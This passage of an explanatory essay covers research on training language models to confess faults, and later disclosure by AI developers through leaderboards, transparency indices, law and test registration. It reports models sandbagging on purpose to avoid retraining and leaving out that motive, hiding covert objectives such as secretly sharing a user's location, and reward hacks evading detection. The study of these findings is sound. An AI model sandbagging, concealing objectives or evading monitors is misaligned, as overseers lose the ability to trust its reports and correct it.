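Barak and colleagues compared the model's reports before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. For each evaluation, they gave a separate judge model a definition of the bad behaviour and had it sort the confessions. A full confession names an instruction and says that the bad behaviour broke it. Weaker ones mention the behaviour elsewhere in the report or say that the model is unsure whether it happened. The rest leave it out or deny it. When the model had misbehaved, training mostly replaced expressions of uncertainty with full confessions.

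*Sandbagging*, or doing badly on purpose, was an apparent exception. In the version MIT Technology Review described, the model received ten easy arithmetic questions and a warning that developers would wipe and retrain it if it got more than half right. It got five right and five wrong. In its confession, it wrote that the wrong answers were intentional.

Barak and colleagues found that full confessions to sandbagging became less common after training. When they read the reports, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the score that would trigger the consequence.

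On this explanation, the model hadn't started denying what it did, but its reports left out its motive. That omission matters because a developer who learns only that five answers were wrong might blame carelessness. It also fits the conjecture, since a judge can quickly check arithmetic but can't see a motive in a list of answers. The evidence for that connection is thin, because it comes from one evaluation and nobody tested whether the model would have mentioned its motive more often if the judge had been able to check it.

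### Faults the model doesn't report

A model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made an error. The replication by abhishuoza supports this. Most incorrect confessions disappeared when the prompt strongly asked models to number every word before reporting. Larger models were more likely to do this counting without the prompt.

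Larger rewards for honesty wouldn't solve this problem, because a confused model already believes its report. The coding model can confess to hardcoding the answer, but not to a security hole it never noticed. A confession that lists no faults is therefore much weaker evidence of good work than an admitted fault is of bad work.

The fixed format of a confession also limits what it reveals. Barak and colleagues concede that a model might honestly answer the developers' questions and still not mention what they didn't know to ask about. They think a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, is more likely to reveal such surprises because it has no fixed format. They also gave confessions to a monitor, another model that looks for signs of particular behaviour. In many of these tests, which mostly concerned whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, the monitor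 did worse with the confession than with the reasoning. However, confessions still work when a model writes no reasoning.

### Was there any dishonesty to correct?

Marks has a more basic objection to reading these results as a gain in honesty. He points out that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training. OpenAI's researchers examined that version's missed confessions too, and found no case where it had deliberately left something out. If the model wasn't hiding anything at the start, the training can't have taught it to stop. Marks thinks it more likely learned to write more thorough reports.

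He first suspected that the model had merely learned to write what its training judge scored highly, but dropped the idea after the researchers explained how they measured the improvement. In the tests, a different judge received a specific question, such as whether the model reported that it had answered problems incorrectly. More thorough reports are useful even if the model is no more honest than before.

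Given this objection, the experiment shows that a model with no apparent tendency to hide its faults can learn to report them better, but not whether separate rewards can overcome a real incentive to conceal. Researchers could test that by training one copy of a model with joined rewards and another with separate ones, but OpenAI's two posts report no such comparison.

### Models under orders to conceal

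In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) began by giving GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a secret one, with instructions to keep the second hidden. For example, while planning a day trip, it had to arrange for an outside email address to receive the user's location indefinitely. When the researchers later asked whether it had a hidden objective, it always said no.

They then trained the model on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of these, it gave a false answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied truthfully. Although none of the exchanges mentioned secret objectives, the trained model admitted to nearly all of its hidden objectives and made false admissions at most 1% of the time when it had none. On further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

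Part of this candour may be disobedience. After the same training, the model followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%, and the order to keep the secret came from the developer. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, but they recommend testing cases where the model can be honest without breaking an order. They also note that a model might be less willing or able to reveal an objective it picked up in training than one it read in its instructions.

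One follow-up experiment by Li and colleagues bears directly on grading honesty by verified evidence. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, so the model presumably believed that answer. When they trained it to say, correctly, that the answer was false, most of the improvement on hidden objectives disappeared. When they trained it to say that the answer was true, as it apparently believed, much of the improvement came back. If a model is sincerely mistaken, a grader that checks admissions against the facts will also train it to contradict what it believes. Such a grader could therefore make reports about those facts more accurate without making the model more honest elsewhere. This is a single result from an old model, which was trained to imitate examples and not with rewards.

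The method has a serious drawback, because it teaches a model to give false answers. Li and colleagues found no significant loss in performance on three difficult benchmarks once they asked the model to reason step by step. But in 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on short factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, and the model trained with the original method got 43% of them wrong.

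The researchers tried to avoid this by training the model to admit its own natural mistakes. This model got only 11% of those factual questions wrong, but it had lost most of its candour. In one test, the researchers supplied an answer as if the model had given it, told the model to argue for it and hide any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. A model trained on invented errors confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own errors, the difference was 5 points, the same as with no training.

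In a further small test, how strongly the model believed its mistakes made little difference. This weakens the obvious explanation, that models believe their own mistakes and so aren't giving up a lie when they admit them. Chaurasia and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

### Does a separate channel help?

Marks also concludes from these experiments that honesty training carries over to new situations only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. He also relies on work by Rowan Wang's team at Anthropic, to which he contributed. Training on honest self-reports raised the average rate of honesty from 27% to 52% in five new settings, three of which used models that the researchers had deliberately trained to lie. The benefit was less consistent in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), where one model became better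 at recognising its own untruthful answers after general honesty training, but a larger one did not.

Wang's team also tried to give models a special section of the response that would always be honest, even when the rest was not. This worked no better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use the section. Models trained to lie about something repeated the lie there. A separate place to confess may therefore matter less than OpenAI's comparison with a tip line suggests. But these experiments don't settle whether a separate reward matters, because they didn't vary the penalty for an admission. Marks still thinks an honest channel should be possible.

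*Split Personality Training* (2026) goes further in separating the two. Its researchers put an "honest persona" in a small set of added weights that they switch off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the persona therefore can't affect that work, whereas confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers. The persona detected reward hacks with 96% accuracy in a model that had learned during training to resist such detection. The separation also avoids the main drawback of Li and colleagues' method, because developers can make the persona as cautious as they like without making the model less accurate.

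### After the admission

Separate rewards protect an admission only if the developer doesn't penalise it in some other way. The Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions, like other monitoring tools, may stop working if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. Penalising a model for what it states in its reasoning can likewise teach it to stop stating it. *Avoiding AI Deception* describes a similar risk with lie detectors: using them in training can make a model honest, but it can also teach the model to evade detection.

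A developer that deducted a point from every answer with a confessed shortcut would be joining the two rewards again, and in the earlier example the honesty bonus would have to exceed 2.5. The developer could instead use the confession to fix the test so that hardcoding the answer no longer passes. Future shortcuts of that kind would then earn nothing whether or not the model admitted them, and admitting them would still carry no penalty.

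Keeping the rewards separate removes the penalty for confessing within training, but a model that cares about more than its score might still have a reason to leave something out if it could foresee what developers do with its confessions. In the sandbagging test, for example, the model gave wrong answers to avoid retraining, and a candid report of that motive could lead to retraining.

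## Does the grader know what evidence exists?

AI developers are also senders, graded by leaderboards that rank their models, researchers who score how much they disclose, and regulators who demand reports. These graders can treat silence as bad news only if they know there was something to report. In the laboratory games, a silent sender left a visible blank where the number should have been, but a developer that runs a test in private and never mentions it leaves no sign that a result is missing.

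### The best of several tries

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model at once and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 43 counting the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten between January and March.

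A simple case shows why the number of tries matters. Suppose a test score is pure luck and can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If a developer runs n tests and publishes the best, the chance that all n scores fall below some value x is xⁿ. The best score therefore averages

n/(n + 1).

One test gives an average of 0.5, and the best of nine gives 0.9, although the model is no better.

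A grader who knows n can allow for this. A single test has a 10% chance of scoring above 0.9, so a score of 0.9 from one test is fairly impressive. The chance that at least one of nine tests scores above 0.9 is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, so 0.9 as the best of nine is ordinary.

If the grader doesn't know n, both developers submit the same report, but the grader can still guess n from the score. If half of developers run one test and half run nine, a published score of 0.9 is about 3.9 times as likely to come from a developer that ran nine, so the grader should be 79% sure that nine tests were run. Correcting the score for this is right on average but unfair to the developer that ran one test, which has no easy way to prove that it didn't run eight others. The senders in Dye's model who have no evidence are in the same position, because they can't show that they have none.

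Real scores are partly luck, and the two sides disagree about how much. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the leaderboard's operator, LMArena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

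The operator's better answer is that the benefit fades, because users keep voting after a model's release and a lucky score drifts back towards the true one. LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more votes arrive. The simulation by Singh and colleagues suggests a much larger effect, although their paper gives two figures for it, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 from twenty. LMArena fairly objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, so the simulation is better evidence that the bias exists than of its size. Even 11 points might move a model up a place or two, since four models were within 17 points of each other.

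Fresh votes don't remove the gain from picking a version that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in their own tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. LMArena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps developers find their best models. It doesn't harm users if they get the version that earned the score, but Singh and colleagues say nothing guarantees that they will.

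The researchers also accuse LMArena of favouring a few large companies on its leaderboard. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

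The operator knows n, unlike the public, so the problem is fairly easy to fix. Singh and colleagues want the operator to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena instead planned to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. Readers would learn something about n from the label, but a developer could avoid it by testing exactly ten versions, and the best of ten scores still averages 0.91 in the simple case above.

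### A list of things to disclose

A grader can detect silence by listing in advance the information it expects. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover topics from the size of the training data to the protection of whistleblowers. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it publishes enough information. Two researchers score each answer independently, and the company can then contest the result. A blank scores zero whatever the reason for it, so the index is a fixed-rule grader.

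The Foundation Model Transparency Index rewards companies for answering, and asking them seems to increase disclosure. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves, and the average score was 37. For the next edition, they asked companies to fill in a report. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that the average had risen to 58 and that companies had revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

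Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average then fell to 41. They take this as a sign that transparency has declined, but much of the fall comes from a change in the list of companies. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points, from 55 to 49. The five that dropped out had averaged about 63, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

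The six-point fall is also hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are reworked and nine are unchanged. Some indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became more lenient. For example, a company can now earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the fall these changes caused.

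The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index. The researchers wrote reports for six companies that did not submit one, including Anthropic and Mistral, and these scored about half as much as the others. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score fell by less than two points, although IBM rose by 31 points and Meta fell by 29.

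Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Neither company gave this information in 2025. Wan and colleagues point out that changes in the indicators cannot explain these losses.

### Why developers leave blanks

The table shows how many of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition disclosed various facts about their main model.

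| Information | Companies that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Who supplied the computing power | 9 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Computation used in the final training run | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
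| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Missing evidence can't explain most of these blanks, because a company that trained a model knows roughly how much data and computation it used, and everyone knows that it knows. A better explanation, and the one companies tend to give, is that disclosure would harm them. For 27 indicators, Anthropic responded that the information is proprietary and that keeping it private protects its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that figures for computation, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models, and that details of its training data could help people poison that data. Wan and colleagues suggest that openness about training data could also hurt companies in copyright lawsuits, a reason the companies didn't mention.

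Disclosure costs would have to differ greatly between companies to explain the scores. IBM earned every point for the resources that went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. One reason may be that IBM sells to businesses, which want assurances about a model's training data before they build on it, whereas consumers seldom ask. *Random Disclosure Costs* would treat this demand as a benefit that offsets the cost of disclosing. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) found a similar divide when it scored 41 model releases on 24 of the index's criteria for the first stage of training. Releases that provided only the finished model met an average of 5.2 criteria, while those open enough for others to reproduce met 16.1, presumably because their developers had little left to protect.

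A few blanks do look like missing evidence. No company reported how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model, and some may never have measured it. Companies that sell to other businesses said they lack information about how customers use their models. Google said the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects. The index now gives credit for some such explanations, so a company that lacks the information can distinguish itself from one that is hiding it. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company never measured its overlap with the test questions or measured it and disliked the result.

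How hard a claim is to prove explains less than the conjecture would predict. Twelve companies published the results of capability tests, but only two published what an outsider would need to repeat them. The other ten made the claim without the proof and still got the index's point for it. Only four companies reported risk tests, and it isn't obvious that these are harder to check than capability tests. A more likely reason for the gap is that good capability results attract customers, while bad risk results could lead to lawsuits.

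Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ended up in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because these companies want to avoid a very low position but gain little from a very high one, which would make the index work rather like a pass mark.

How transparent the industry looks depends on the grader's questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for, and the average was 64%. Two small Llama models from Meta scored 74%, while Meta's larger Llama 4 scored 31 out of 100 on the transparency index. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a developer could truthfully advertise the higher score.

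### What the law asks for

California and the European Union now require some disclosures by law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most strictly to large companies that train the most computationally demanding models. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under that framework, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

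The framework gives the public a partial list of what to expect. If a company promises to test every model for whether it can help make biological weapons, and a release report doesn't include that test, readers can tell it's missing. The law lets companies black out trade secrets and security details, but they generally have to say what sort of information they removed and why. However, the company writes its own framework, and the law doesn't require it to publish a log of every test, including those outside the framework, or to say how many versions it tried.

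In the EU, regulators see more than the public does. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data but, according to Wan and colleagues, little else. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which seven of the 13 companies in the index had fully signed by late 2025. For the models that pose the greatest risks, signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on their risk assessments and evaluation results. They need to publish a summary of it only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing those risks. The regulator can therefore ask about a test that seems to be missing, while an outside reader may not know that the full report mentions it.

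Neither regime gives a grader everything it would need to count unpublished tests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that comes closer. Developers would tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, the results of internal and external safety tests, and "near misses" in which a system could have caused harm but didn't. Reporting an upcoming training run is especially useful here, because the developer reveals that a model will exist before it knows how well the model will perform. Commercially sensitive details of this kind would be kept from other developers and outside experts, so disclosing them would harm the developer less.

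### Registering tests in advance

Medicine has a more direct remedy for unpublished tests. Before a clinical trial begins, its researchers enter it in a register, along with the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment works. They can still withhold the results, but they can't hide that the trial took place.

A 2008 study of antidepressants by Erick Turner and colleagues shows how much can be learned from a register of trials. Drug companies in the United States must register trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they want to use them to support a drug's approval. Turner's team traced 74 such trials and compared the FDA's verdict on each with what appeared in medical journals.

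| FDA's verdict | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Someone who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 94% of them apparently positive, but the FDA considered only 51% of the 74 registered trials positive. A reader who also had the register could have noticed that 23 trials were missing, assumed that none of them was positive, and been right about 22. Full disclosure depends on this inference, which the list of registered trials makes possible.

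The list alone wouldn't have exposed the 11 disappointing trials that the journals presented as successes. A reader would also have needed to know what the researchers originally meant to measure, because a trial that records twenty outcomes will often show a benefit on one of them by chance. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Researchers began to declare their main outcome publicly in advance around 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 afterwards. Other changes may have contributed to the drop. For example, ordinary care for heart patients improved, which may have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

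Registration doesn't guarantee that results appear. US law requires many trials to report their results within a year of finishing, but in 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that only 41% of the 4,209 trials they checked had met the deadline. About 64% had reported results, on time or late. The register at least let them identify the overdue trials.

An AI developer could similarly register which version of a model it would test, on what, and how many times. But a developer can run a benchmark on its own computers first and register it only if the score is good. Clinical trials are hard to run in secret because they need patients, doctors and official approval. Registration of AI tests is therefore most credible when someone else controls the test, as LMArena does with its leaderboard, or when an outside evaluator keeps the questions secret until the developer has registered. Within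 a company, a log that the tested model can't alter serves the same purpose, but outsiders rarely see such logs.

A register would also show which tests a developer never ran. Like a duty to disclose, it could let developers protect themselves by not testing, unless a regulator specified which tests every developer must run and treated a missing test as a failed one.
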